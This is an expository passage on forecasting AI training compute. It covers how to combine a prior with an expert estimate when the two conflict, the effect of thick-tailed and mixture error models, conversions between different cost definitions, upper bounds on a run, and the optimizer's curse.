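Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar also ran biological anchors with a "most aggressive" and a "most conservative" set of inputs, which gave medians of about 2065 and after 2100. They describe this range as equivalent to a 90% interval. But each set moves hardware, spending and algorithms to their 5th or 95th percentiles, all in the same direction. If the three inputs are equally uncertain, the range covers 90% only when they are perfectly correlated. It covers 96% at a correlation of 0.5 and 99.6% if they are independent. The range also takes Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement as given, so it is a poor measure of the total uncertainty in the date.

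The new dates also don't represent what the superforecasters believed. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a median probability of 3.75% to transformative AI by 2070, whereas with their own inputs the biological anchors model gives 35% and the Direct Approach gives 53%. They presumably disagreed with the models' other assumptions far more than with the growth rates.

### When the trend breaks

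All these projections assume that growth continues at a steady rate, even if that rate is uncertain. GPT-5 shows how this assumption can fail. Each whole-numbered GPT model before it had used about 100 times the training compute of its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the next such step at 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. But according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was released six months earlier.

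OpenAI has published neither figure. At 40% utilisation, the chip count and duration in the first section imply about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 would then have fallen short of the old pattern by at least 0.6 orders of magnitude, and possibly by much more.

Epoch AI attributes the break to a change in method. Until 2024, most developers spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model responds. New techniques for training models to reason then made extra post-training so useful that a developer could cut pre-training tenfold without losing performance. OpenAI couldn't yet scale up those techniques on a model as large as GPT-4.5, and it was under competitive pressure to release something soon. OpenAI's research and development spending on compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion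 in 2025, so a forecast of company-wide spending would not have shown the break.

The trend in the largest runs didn't reverse either, since xAI released Grok 4 a month before GPT-5. But the largest models were no longer necessarily the best. Epoch AI notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied compute by 56. A forecaster who used the trend in the largest runs to predict a typical leading model's compute would have overestimated it by about 1.3 orders of magnitude.

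The effect of a break on later forecasts depends on what follows it. If the dip is temporary and compute returns to the old trend line, long-range forecasts need no change. If growth resumes at the old rate from the lower level, every later forecast is too high by the same amount. If growth is permanently slower, the error grows each year.

Epoch AI expected a temporary dip in total training compute. Post-training compute was growing perhaps tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would rise from 1% to 100% of pre-training compute in eight months. After that, developers could no longer scale it up cheaply, and total compute would have to rise again. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though it noted that a shortage of good data or training tasks might prevent this.

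Some changes in slope are easier to anticipate. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Without that third, growth would fall from 0.7 orders of magnitude a year to 0.47, or from 5 times a year to 2.9. After five years, training compute would be lower by a factor of 15. Developers could compensate by adding chips faster, so a forecaster should assign the slowdown a probability rather than assume it will happen.

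A mixture of scenarios represents a break better than a wider s_g, which raises the chance of unusually fast growth as much as the chance of a stall. Suppose the forecaster wants to predict the compute of the constructed model's successor, due two years later. Starting from the basic posterior of 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, growth of 5 times a year gives a median of 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With the growth range of 4 to 6 times a year and the same yearly shocks, the 90% interval is 9 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

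One of the four steps from GPT-1 to GPT-5 broke the pattern, which suggests a 25% chance of a break, though four steps are very little evidence. If a break means that the successor uses about as much compute as its predecessor, the median falls to 4.4 × 10²⁷ and the 90% interval becomes 1 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁸. The lower end falls by a factor of nine, while the upper end hardly changes.

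## When the prior and the expert are far apart

Suppose a forecaster's prior for a training run has a median of 10²⁶ FLOP, an expert publishes a median of 10²⁸, and both give 90% intervals that extend a factor of 3 either side. The basic update produces a median of 10²⁷ and a 90% interval that extends a factor of 2.2 either side. The new median is 3.4 standard deviations from each original median, and the forecaster and the expert each gave only about 1% probability to the new interval. The posterior would have been exactly as wide if the expert had agreed with the forecaster.

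### Why normal errors meet in the middle

The logarithm of a normal density falls with the square of the distance from its centre, so two moderate distances lower the combined density less than one long one. At 10²⁷, the midpoint, the two squared distances add up to 24. At either source's median, one distance is zero and the other is 6.9 standard deviations, so the total is 48. The combined density is proportional to the exponential of minus half the total, which makes the midpoint about 150,000 times as probable as either median.

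The width of the combined distribution does not depend on how far apart the prior and the expert are. A wider gap only shifts the peak and lowers it, and rescaling then removes the change in height, which was the only sign of the disagreement. *Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) calls the result an undesirable compromise, concentrated where no source of information supports it.

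*Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) describes the same insensitivity in a wider family of standard models and mentions replacing the single prior with a set of priors as one response. A forecaster who would accept any prior width from a factor of 3 to a factor of 31 gets posterior medians from 10²⁷ to 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the expert had said 10²⁶, every prior in the set would have given a posterior median of 10²⁶. The spread of the medians therefore shows that the prior and the expert conflict, which a single posterior would not show.

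### A check to run first

Before updating, the forecaster can divide the gap between the medians by the standard deviation that the gap ought to have:

z = |mₑ − m₀| / √(s₀² + sₑ²)

If both sources state their uncertainty accurately and their errors are independent, z exceeds 2 about one time in twenty. In the running example, z is 0.6, and a gap at least that large would occur 52% of the time. Here z is 4.9, and a gap at least that large would occur about once in a million times. Because z depends on the interval widths as much as on the gap, an expert estimate of 10²⁸ would give a z of only 1.8 with the running example's wider intervals. If the two errors are positively correlated, the expected gap is smaller, so z understates how surprising the disagreement is.

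Statisticians call this a check for prior-data conflict, with the expert's estimate treated here as the data. Penn's (2026) *bayprior*, a software package for clinical trials, uses the same formula and by default flags a conflict when the probability of a gap this large is below 5%. The package reports four other measures, but Penn notes that all five depend on the distance between the two centres relative to their spreads, so they aren't five separate pieces of evidence. He also warns that such checks usually have too little statistical power to support a yes-or-no decision.

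The probability goes back to Box (1980), who asked how unusual the data would be if the model and the prior were both right. Evans and Moshonov (2006) narrowed the test to the part of the data that carries information about the unknown quantity, so that it checks the prior and not the error model. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) instead measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. With a single normal estimate, all three give the same probability, because a larger gap between the prior and the estimate always lowers the estimate's predictive density and moves the posterior further.

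Veen, Stoel and colleagues (2017), in *Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts' Beliefs*, object to the arbitrary cut-off in these tests. They instead use the information loss from describing the data with the prior, divided by the loss from describing them with a deliberately uninformative benchmark. A ratio above one means that the prior does worse than the benchmark. With a benchmark that is flat from 10²⁴ to 10³⁰ FLOP, the ratio is 0.48 in the running example and 15 here. Doubling the benchmark's range on the log scale lowers these to 0.27 and 10. The forecaster's choice of benchmark is therefore still arbitrary, but this change leaves both ratios on the same side of one.

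No version of the check can show whether the prior or the expert is wrong. With many observations, an analyst can use their scatter to test the error model and then test the prior separately, but a single published estimate has no scatter. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) says that a prior fails when the true value lies in its tails, and the check detects this reliably only as data accumulate.

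That paper and *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026) both warn that conflict also makes the posterior more sensitive to the prior's details. Widening the prior here from a factor of 3 to a factor of 4 raises the posterior median by 70%, while the same proportional widening of s₀ in the running example raises that example's median by 16%.

*The Measurement of Statistical Evidence* describes one remedy for a failed prior, which is to replace it with weaker priors, in a sequence fixed in advance, until the conflict disappears. The forecaster still has to decide whose interval was too narrow, because the posterior median depends on which one they widen. To bring z down to 2, the prior has to widen to a factor of nearly 40, which makes the median 6.8 × 10²⁷. Widening the expert's interval by as much instead gives 1.5 × 10²⁶, and widening both equally leaves the median at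 10²⁷, within a factor of 6.6.

### Errors with thicker tails

Student's t distribution looks like a normal curve in the middle but gives more probability to large errors. A number called the degrees of freedom, ν, controls how much more. The density of an error e is proportional to

(1 + e²/(νc²))^(−(ν+1)/2)

where c sets the scale. As ν grows, the curve approaches a normal one. At ν = 3, a c of 0.203 keeps the 90% interval at a factor of 3. A miss by more than a factor of 100 then has a probability of about 1 in 450, whereas the normal curve with the same 90% interval makes it 1 in 190 billion.

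Under a normal curve, an estimate pulls the posterior harder the further away it is. Under a t curve with ν = 3 and this scale, the pull is strongest when the estimate is a factor of 2.2 away, then fades towards zero as the distance grows. If the expert's errors follow the t curve and the prior stays normal, the posterior median is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, within a factor of 3.2, and the expert's estimate has hardly any effect. An estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP would have moved the median further, to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

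Giving the t curve to the prior and the normal curve to the expert reverses the result, and the median becomes 6.6 × 10²⁷. *Bayesian surprise* (2017), a short post on a statistics blog, explains why. Under these models, the source with the t curve is sometimes far from the truth, but the source with the normal curve never is. When the two sources are far apart, the update therefore rejects the one with the t curve, which was the expert in the first case and is the prior in the second.

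Dawid (1973) and O'Hagan (1979) worked out early conditions under which this happens. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of such results, from one estimate of one quantity to models with many unknowns. They add that the theory doesn't cover models as complicated as those in everyday use. The compute case is the simplest kind, for which the proofs are complete.

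If both sources get t curves with ν = 3, the posterior has two peaks, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 8.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the density at 10²⁷ is 15% of its height at the peaks. The 90% interval runs from 7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁸. The median is still 10²⁷, but it is a poor forecast because the truth has only a 16% chance of being within half an order of magnitude of it. For two t curves with the same scale c, the second peak appears once the gap between the medians exceeds 2c√ν, which here is a factor of 5.

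*Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) says that replacing a normal distribution with a thick-tailed one should give similar answers when there is no conflict. In the running example, using a t curve with ν = 3 for the expert raises the posterior median from 3.0 to 3.6 × 10²⁶. The median rises because a t curve is more sharply peaked than a normal curve with the same 90% interval, so an expert estimate fairly close to the prior gets more weight.

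### A chance that the expert is simply wrong

A mixture distribution can account for the possibility that the expert made a gross error, such as misplacing a decimal point or trusting a fabricated leak. For example, it could assign a 95% chance that the published figure is accurate to within the stated factor of 3, and a 5% chance that a gross error leaves it accurate only to within a factor of 1,000.

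The forecaster compares how likely the gap of two orders of magnitude is with and without a gross error by the expert. The density at that gap is 0.12 with a gross error and 0.0000067 without one, a ratio of about 18,000. Multiplying the prior odds of 5 to 95 by this ratio raises the probability of a gross error to 99.9%. The posterior median is then 1.1 × 10²⁶, within a factor of 3. In the running example, where the two sources roughly agree, the same calculation lowers the probability of a gross error from 5% to 3%.

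The mixture avoids a problem that GiveWell raised with using a flat probability of error. If someone judges an extravagant estimate 99.99% likely to be worthless but still multiplies the remaining 0.01% by the claimed benefit, a large enough claim outweighs that discount, however poor the evidence. In the mixture, the probability of error starts at 5% and rises with the size of the claim. An expert estimate of 10²⁷ would raise it to 16%.

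The expert may also have correctly estimated a different quantity. Final training runs took roughly a tenth to a quarter of the research compute budgets counted in the previous section. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the expert's 10²⁸ covers a developer's whole research programme, which would make it 4 to 10 times too high for the run (a 90% interval). The gap is about 2,700 times more likely under that mix-up than under an accurate estimate, so the probability of the mix-up rises to 99%. The posterior median becomes 3.6 × 10²⁶, within a factor of 2.2, because the expert's figure is still informative after the forecaster corrects for the mix-up.

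Neither of these mixtures allows for the possibility that the forecaster's prior is wrong. Penn's package includes a method that does, the "robust mixture prior" from Schmidli and colleagues (2014), which combines the prior with a vague component. Penn gives that component a weight of 20% in his example. In the next table, either source can fail, and a source that fails is accurate only to within a factor of 1,000.

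| Chance the expert fails | Chance the prior fails | Posterior median (FLOP) | Chance above 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.1% |
| 20% | 5% | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 19% |
| 5% | 5% | 10²⁷, between two peaks | 50% |
| 5% | 20% | 7.3 × 10²⁷ | 81% |

In the first row, how much the forecaster initially doubted the expert hardly matters, because even a 1 in 1,000 starting probability that the expert is wrong would rise to 95%. When both sources can fail, the answer depends almost entirely on which one the forecaster trusted less beforehand.

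### How few data can settle the choice

Tail thickness matters about as much as the mixture weights. In the next table, the prior stays normal and ν varies for the expert, with the 90% interval fixed at a factor of 3.

| Expert's errors | Chance of a miss by more than a factor of 100 | Posterior median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 190 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| t, ν = 30 | 1 in 15 million | 6.4 × 10²⁶ |
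| t, ν = 10 | 1 in 50,000 | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
| t, ν = 3 | 1 in 450 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| t, ν = 1 | 1 in 40 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

A track record could distinguish the last row from the others, but telling ν = 10 from ν = 30 by counting such misses would take tens of thousands of scored compute estimates, which nobody has. The forecaster has to use evidence from other fields or reason from how the errors arise.

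The thick-tailed errors in Mosleh and Feldman's collection suggest a ν between 1 and 2. On the log scale, the 90% range of errors for physical quantities is 1.76 times as wide as the 80% range. For a t curve, this ratio is 1.55 at ν = 2 and 2.05 at ν = 1. But the collection pools thousands of estimates from experts of very different quality. Even if each expert's errors followed a normal curve, combining curves of different widths would produce thick tails.

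A single expert's record gives a less arbitrary value of ν, the degrees of freedom. If the errors are normal but the forecaster has estimated the widening factor from n independent past cases, the next error follows a t distribution with about n degrees of freedom. Its tails are thicker than the normal's because the true width is unknown. A widening factor with the weight of ten cases therefore suggests ν = 10. The compute forecasts found earlier are worth two independent cases, so on their own they would suggest ν = 2. The t distribution covers ordinary errors of unknown size but not misread units or a different definition, for which a mixture is more suitable.

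### The dispute over tails

GiveWell's argument for discounting rough estimates used normal curves for both the prior and the errors. Critics accepted the discounting but objected to the prior's thin tail. The fullest exchange followed *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, a November 2011 GiveWell post by co-founder Holden Karnofsky that applied the same model to charities with several independent estimates.

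Carl Shulman argued in the comments that a normal prior makes some well-documented successes unbelievable. Under that prior, the probability that a charity is more than four standard deviations above the median is one in tens of thousands, and for more than seven it is one in hundreds of billions. Yet vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. Someone who held the normal prior would always think a hoax or a systematic error more likely than a charity 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile, even after seeing the results of smallpox vaccination.

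He also pointed out an absurd consequence, the "Charity Doomsday Argument". If humanity has a long and populous future ahead, then some past efforts to prevent extinction were immensely cost-effective, such as tracking large asteroids for a few million dollars a year. Under the prior, almost certainly nothing is that cost-effective, so humanity would have no such future. Nobody should be able to reach that conclusion just by thinking about charities. Shulman thought a log-normal prior had the same problem to a lesser degree.

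The compute case has a similar flaw. With a normal prior of 10²⁶ FLOP within a factor of 3, the probability of a run above 10²⁸ is about 3 in a trillion. If the developer then published complete training logs showing 10²⁸, the forecaster would have to conclude that the logs were forged. Nobody would draw that conclusion, which is good evidence that the prior's tail is too thin.

Toby Ord proposed a prior that mixes normal, log-normal and even more skewed distributions. He argued that a log-normal has too thin a right tail and gives no probability to harmful programmes. Nick Beckstead thought the normal prior was fairly reasonable for health charities in poor countries, where the spread of results is partly known, but not for efforts to reduce extinction risk. On that view, a prior for compute can have thinner tails when it is based on many comparable runs than when the developer is trying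 something new.

Karnofsky agreed that a literal normal prior on lives saved was unreasonable, but he defended a log-normal one and said the argument would broadly hold even for a power law, which has a much thicker tail. His reason was that, in his model, the standard deviation of a rough estimate's error equals the estimate itself, so the chance that the programme is no better than average stays the same however large the estimate is. As the estimate grows, the error curve spreads until it is nearly flat across the values that are plausible under the prior, so the estimate barely changes the prior.

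Ord doubted that errors grow this fast, and suggested an error of half the estimate or its square root. Measured in standard deviations of the prior, the adjusted estimate never exceeds 0.5 under Karnofsky's rule. If a claim of X has an error of X/2, the adjusted estimate peaks at 1 when X is 2 and then falls. If the error is √X, the adjusted estimate is X/(1 + X), which keeps rising towards 1, so a larger claim always moves the forecaster further. Karnofsky replied that only a proportional rule keeps the chance of an average programme constant.

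A thick-tailed prior combined with normal errors would make a forecaster far too credulous. It is the combination that gave 6.6 × 10²⁷ above, nearly the expert's own figure. Critics who want thick tails for true values need a reason to deny them to errors, and there are good reasons not to. Nobody knows an estimate's true margin of error, and doubt about the margin thickens the tail even when each error is normal. If both curves are t distributions, the odds that the truth is near the expert rather than near the prior change, for large gaps, roughly in proportion to

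gap^(νₑ − ν₀)

where νₑ and ν₀ are the degrees of freedom for the expert and the prior. If the expert's errors have the thicker tail, a bigger claim deserves less belief. If the prior does, it deserves more. With equal tails, the odds settle at a fixed value however large the gap becomes.

Both sides were therefore partly right, and examining the prior alone can't settle the argument. For compute, errors by a factor of 100 look at least as likely as runs 100 times larger than the estimate from a well-founded prior, so a forecaster with no further information should probably report a distribution with two peaks.

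Adding a third source does more to resolve the conflict than choosing a better tail. Suppose the expert and the prior each have a 5% chance of failing, so the two peaks are equal. A second expert then independently publishes 10²⁸ within a factor of 3. Two experts are unlikely to make unrelated gross errors and arrive at the same number, so the probability of the upper peak rises from one half to about 99%. If the second expert relied on the same leak as the first, the probability should hardly change.

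## Definitions, limits and maxima

An expert's estimate can be correct and still mislead a forecaster if it is for a different quantity from the one being forecast. The forecaster can't detect this mismatch from the published interval, which describes only the expert's uncertainty about the quantity the expert estimated.

### One model, several costs

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of some models in more than one way. Two of these are BLOOM-176B, from an open research collaboration, and Meta's OPT-175B, whose developers disclosed enough to check the estimates. The amortised cost in the table is the value lost by the hardware plus the cost of energy.

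| Model | Amortised | Cloud rental | Hardware purchase | From developers' figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $40 million | – | $800 million | – |
| BLOOM-176B | $0.8 million | $2.0 million | – | about $1.2 million |
| OPT-175B | $0.7 million | $1.5 million | – | $2.0 million |

Estimates from cloud prices are 2.5 times the amortised cost for BLOOM and 2.1 times for OPT. The cloud estimate is too high by a factor of 1.7 for BLOOM and too low by a factor of 1.3 for OPT, so neither method is consistently closer to the actual cost. The factor of 1.7 assumes that the final BLOOM run's share of the grant matched its 37% share of the project's energy. For GPT-4, counting the hardware used throughout development raises the estimate from $40 million to $90 million.

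The factor of 20 between GPT-4's purchase price and its amortised cost depends on how long the run took. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses 0.14 orders of magnitude of value a year, or 28%. A new cluster then loses 2.6% of its price in a 30-day run, which makes the purchase price 38 times the amortised hardware cost. In a nine-month run it loses 21%, and the ratio is less than 5.

In 2024 Dario Amodei said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. Cottier and colleagues took this to mean an amortised cost, although their trend doesn't reach $1 billion until 2027. If he meant the price of the cluster, dividing by 20, GPT-4's ratio of cluster price to amortised cost, gives an amortised cost of $50 million. The estimates used earlier for the most expensive run of 2024, $178 million to $390 million, are between these two amortised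 costs.

### Converting before combining

On the log scale, a conversion is a subtraction. Suppose the expert's figure is c times the quantity the forecaster wants, where log₁₀ c has median m_c and standard deviation s_c. The converted estimate then has

m = mₑ − m_c

s² = sₑ² + s_c²

and the forecaster updates on it as usual.

Suppose the constructed expert's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP covers the model's whole development, and the forecaster wants only the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that total development compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. Their evidence was thin and came from older models. For example, OPT's developers estimated that their total compute was roughly twice that of the largest run, and smaller versions of BLOOM used about 63% of that project's compute.

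Newer models have a higher ratio. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured it for Olmo 3, an open family of models, in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. Development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million chip-hours, so the total was 5.6 times what the final runs used. The ratio was about 2 in the team's earlier work, which focused on pre-training. They attribute the increase to extra training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. The spending shares that Denain and Wu found at three companies imply ratios of 4 to 10.

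| Assumed ratio (90% interval) | Expert's figure for the final run (FLOP) | Posterior median (FLOP) | Posterior s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversion | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.50 |
| 1.2 to 4 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 0.52 |
| 4 to 10 | 7.9 × 10²⁵ | 8.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.51 |
| 1.2 to 10 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 0.54 |

The uncertainty of the conversion barely widens the posterior, because the expert's s is much larger. The choice of ratio matters more, since the median in the third row is half that in the second. For a recent model I would start from the third row but widen the interval, because even the recent ratios don't all measure the same thing. Olmo 3's "final runs" include two model sizes and several variants. If the final run means only the largest pre-training run, Olmo 3's ratio is 8 instead of 5.6. Denain and Wu's ratios are for spending, and they note that experiments use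 chips less efficiently than final runs do. If a final run takes 10% of the spending and experiments get half its utilisation, the run accounts for 18% of the FLOP, so the FLOP ratio is 5.5 while the spending ratio is 10.

Some papers state what their published costs cover. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and says that this excludes earlier research and experiments. At Olmo 3's ratio, the whole development would have cost about $31 million.

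If a forecaster converts two experts' figures with the same ratio, the figures also share an error. With the range of 1.2 to 10 and two experts who each claim a factor of 10, the correlation is about 0.17, small enough to ignore in rough work.

### Unknowns with only two answers

The MedBERT paper reports a week of training on one V100 chip, but not the number format or whether the training used the chip's tensor cores, which are circuits for fast matrix multiplication. Epoch AI estimates that these details could change the compute by a factor of 4. The week comes to 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP with the speed and utilisation assumed for ImageGPT, which used the same type of chip. Under the alternative assumption, it comes to a quarter of that, 5.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

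Suppose the two are equally likely and the utilisation is right to within a factor of 1.5 (s = 0.11). The distribution then has two narrow peaks. A single log-normal with the same mean and variance on the log scale has a median of 1.1 × 10¹⁹ and an s of 0.32. Under this log-normal, the chance that the truth is within a factor of 1.5 of the median is 42%. Under the two-peaked distribution, it is only 12%, because the median falls in the gap between the peaks.

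An equal mixture of two normal curves with the same standard deviation s has two peaks only if their centres are more than 2s apart. A factor of 4 is 0.60 orders of magnitude, so it produces two peaks only when everything else is known to within a factor of about 3. The constructed expert's uncertainty is a factor of 10, so the same ambiguity would only make an already wide curve slightly wider. Current number formats often make a smaller difference than a factor of 4. For a model trained in an 8-bit format, Denain and Wu raise the chip's assumed peak speed by a factor of only 1.5.

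To update a two-peaked estimate, the forecaster applies the basic formula to each peak, then multiplies each peak's weight by how well it fits the prior:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−gap² / 2(s₀² + s²)) / √(s₀² + s²)

where the gap is the distance from the prior median to that peak. Suppose the constructed run used either 5 × 10²⁶ or 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on the format, with each figure accurate to within a factor of 1.5. The constructed prior changes the weights from 50% each to 43% for the higher figure and 57% for the lower one. A prior this vague can hardly choose between them, whereas one sentence from the developer about the format would settle it.

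### "At least" and "at most"

A one-sided claim has no centre, so it can't be used in the formula as an estimate. If the claim is certain, the forecaster deletes the part of the distribution the claim rules out and rescales the rest. Suppose that, after the basic update, the developer states in a legal filing that the constructed run used at least 10²⁶ FLOP. This removes the lowest 17% of the posterior. The median rises from 3.0 × 10²⁶ to 3.9 × 10²⁶, and the 90% interval becomes 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 2.3 × 10²⁷.

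If the source could be wrong, the forecaster reduces the probability of a run below 10²⁶ instead of setting it to zero. Suppose the source is nine times as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false. That probability then falls from 17% to 2%, and the median is 3.8 × 10²⁶, almost the same as if the claim were certain.

How the speaker chose the number matters more. A legal threshold is fixed in advance, so readers can't tell from a filing how far a run exceeded it. But an executive who volunteers "at least 10²⁶" would probably have said "at least 10²⁷" if that were also true. If the speaker always names the highest power of ten that the run passed, the run was also no larger than 10²⁷, and the median is 3.1 × 10²⁶.

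### Limits on power and money

Physical limits work like "at most" claims, except that the forecaster has to estimate the limit. By Epoch AI's formula, an H100 running at full power needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. If the hypothetical developer's largest site has 400 megawatts, it can run about 290,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these chips would perform 10²⁷ operations in 100 days.

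Truncating the basic posterior at 10²⁷ operations lowers the median from 3.0 × 10²⁶ to 2.4 × 10²⁶, but it also rules out any larger run, which is too strong an assumption. The run might have lasted longer. Epoch AI suggests that training remains worthwhile for up to about nine months, and a run of that length at the same site would perform 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations. The site may also have grown. Cottier and colleagues found that the power capacity for the largest runs was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, so a limit based on last year's capacity could easily be half what it should be.

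A better method is to give the limit its own log-normal distribution and multiply the density at each possible value by the probability that the limit is above that value. With a limit of 10²⁷ known to within a factor of 3, the chance of a run above 10²⁷ falls from 15% to about 5%, and the median is 2.3 × 10²⁶.

This deletes values above the limit, which is right for a run that has already happened. A forecast of future spending often describes what a developer would spend if nothing stopped it. In that case, values above the limit should move down to it, because a developer that wants a bigger run than it can afford will probably still train the biggest one it can. If the constructed posterior were such a forecast and the limit were exactly 10²⁷, the median would stay at 3.0 × 10²⁶ and 15% of the probability would move to the limit.

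The Direct Approach moves values down in this way, but gradually. With v for projected spending and l for the limit, Epoch AI uses

l × (1 − exp(−v/l))

The formula gives 63% of the limit when projected spending equals the limit, and approaches the limit as projected spending grows. At 2023 world output, the limit has a median of about $165 billion and an 80% interval of $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. Under the revised growth trend, median spending in 2030 is $108 billion. The formula reduces this to $79 billion at the median limit, $16 billion at the low end of the interval and $105 billion at the high end, so it can lower spending noticeably even when the projection is below the limit.

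The published specification also reverses the limit on gains from specialised chips. Epoch AI caps these gains at a factor of 250, but the printed formula takes the larger of 250 and the projected gain, which makes 250 a minimum. The error is probably only in the write-up, because the stated hardware value for 2023 doesn't include a gain that large.

### From an upper bound to a distribution

The Direct Approach's compute requirement is an upper bound because somebody might find a way to build a transformative model with less compute than it takes to imitate human reasoning. Epoch AI thinks the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, so it narrows the distribution to 5/7 of its width around 10²⁵ FLOP.

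A bound of 10³² becomes 10³⁰, and a bound of 10³⁹ becomes 10³⁵. But the rule raises a bound of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰, although the argument only supports lowering it. If the true requirement is the bound minus some unknown gap, and the gap is independent of the bound, uncertainty about the gap should widen the distribution. With an s of 1 for the gap, the overall s would rise from 7 to 7.1 instead of falling to 5. The 5/7 rule makes sense only if high bounds exceed the true requirement by more than low bounds do. That is plausible, but Epoch AI gives no evidence for it.

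Epoch AI's adjustment for small requirements is better than a hard cut at 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale that developers had already reached. Epoch AI assumes that transformative AI arrives at random, at a yearly rate that rises with the 0.3 power of the compute used. It then updates on eight years of runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP, two years at 10²³ and one year at 10²⁵, none of which produced transformative AI. If the requirement is the scale at which one arrival a year is expected, a requirement of 10²⁴ FLOP keeps 5% of its original weight, 10²⁵ keeps 22% and 10³⁰ keeps 95%. A hard cut would have removed 10²⁴ completely, after only one year of evidence at 10²⁵.

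### The largest of several estimates

Suppose ten models each used 10²⁶ FLOP, and an analyst estimates each one independently with an s of 0.61. The highest estimate will typically be about 8.6 × 10²⁶. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the ten probably has a large upward error.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and proved that it is general. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out the proof, which compares the chosen model, the one with the highest estimate, to the model with the highest true value. The chosen model's estimate is at least as high as the other model's, and its true value is no higher. Its error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the other model's error, which averages zero.

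The next table gives the average excess when all the true values are equal.

| Estimates compared | Excess, in units of s | Each within a factor of 3 | Each within a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.5 times too high | 2.2 times |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.2 times | 5.1 times |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 times | 8.6 times |
| 30 | about 2 | 3.8 times | 16 times |

The excess shrinks when the true values differ, but more slowly than *The Optimizer's Curse* originally reported. For three models whose true values are one s apart, the paper gave an excess of 0.22 s. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this to 0.54 s after a reader found an error in the simulation. This means that for estimates within a factor of 10, the highest is about 2.1 times too high on average, not 1.4. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old figures.

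Shared errors also reduce the excess, because an assumption that raises every estimate equally doesn't affect which one is highest, although the shared error itself remains. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the highest of the ten estimates is too high by a factor of 4.6 instead of 8.6.

The effect may already be present in the constructed prior, because its anchor is the largest known run in a database of estimates. If two other runs were close to it in size, with the runs spaced one s apart and each estimated to within a factor of 3, the anchor would be about 1.4 times too high, and the prior median should be 7 × 10²⁵ instead of 10²⁶.

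### Correcting by shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to apply the basic update to every estimate before comparing them. The prior median is the common centre of the true values, and s₀ is their standard deviation around it, τ. If models scatter around the trend by 0.75, as assumed earlier, and estimates are within a factor of 10, each estimate keeps 0.60 of its distance from the centre. The highest of ten estimates then falls by a factor of 3.9 on average, which equals its expected excess over the true value.

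A forecaster who updates on 5 × 10²⁶ from a sound prior for that model therefore needs no further correction, even if the figure was the highest of ten estimates for ten different models. A correction is needed when several analysts estimate the same model and only the highest figure is published. If the constructed 5 × 10²⁶ is the highest of five independent estimates, it is typically 5.1 times too high. Correcting for this lowers the posterior median to about 10²⁶, compared with 3.0 × 10²⁶ if the forecaster treats the figure as the only estimate.

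When estimates differ in precision, shrinkage can change which model ranks first. A commenter on the forum post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has a precise label of 50 coins. The other nine each contain 45, but their labels are very imprecise, and the highest is 60. For compute, with a centre of 10²⁶ and the same scatter, a "Confident" estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ shrinks to 2.6 × 10²⁶, and a "Speculative" estimate of 6 × 10²⁶ shrinks to 2.1 × 10²⁶. The model with the lower original estimate therefore probably used more compute.

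Several commenters asked where the prior should come from, and Ben-Haim raises the same objection. His alternative, which needs no prior, ranks options by how large an error each could have and still meet a chosen target. For a target of 10²⁶ FLOP, the "Confident" estimate could be 1.6 standard deviations too high and the "Speculative" one only 0.9, so this method also ranks the lower estimate first. However, it doesn't correct either estimate, and forecasters usually need a corrected figure.

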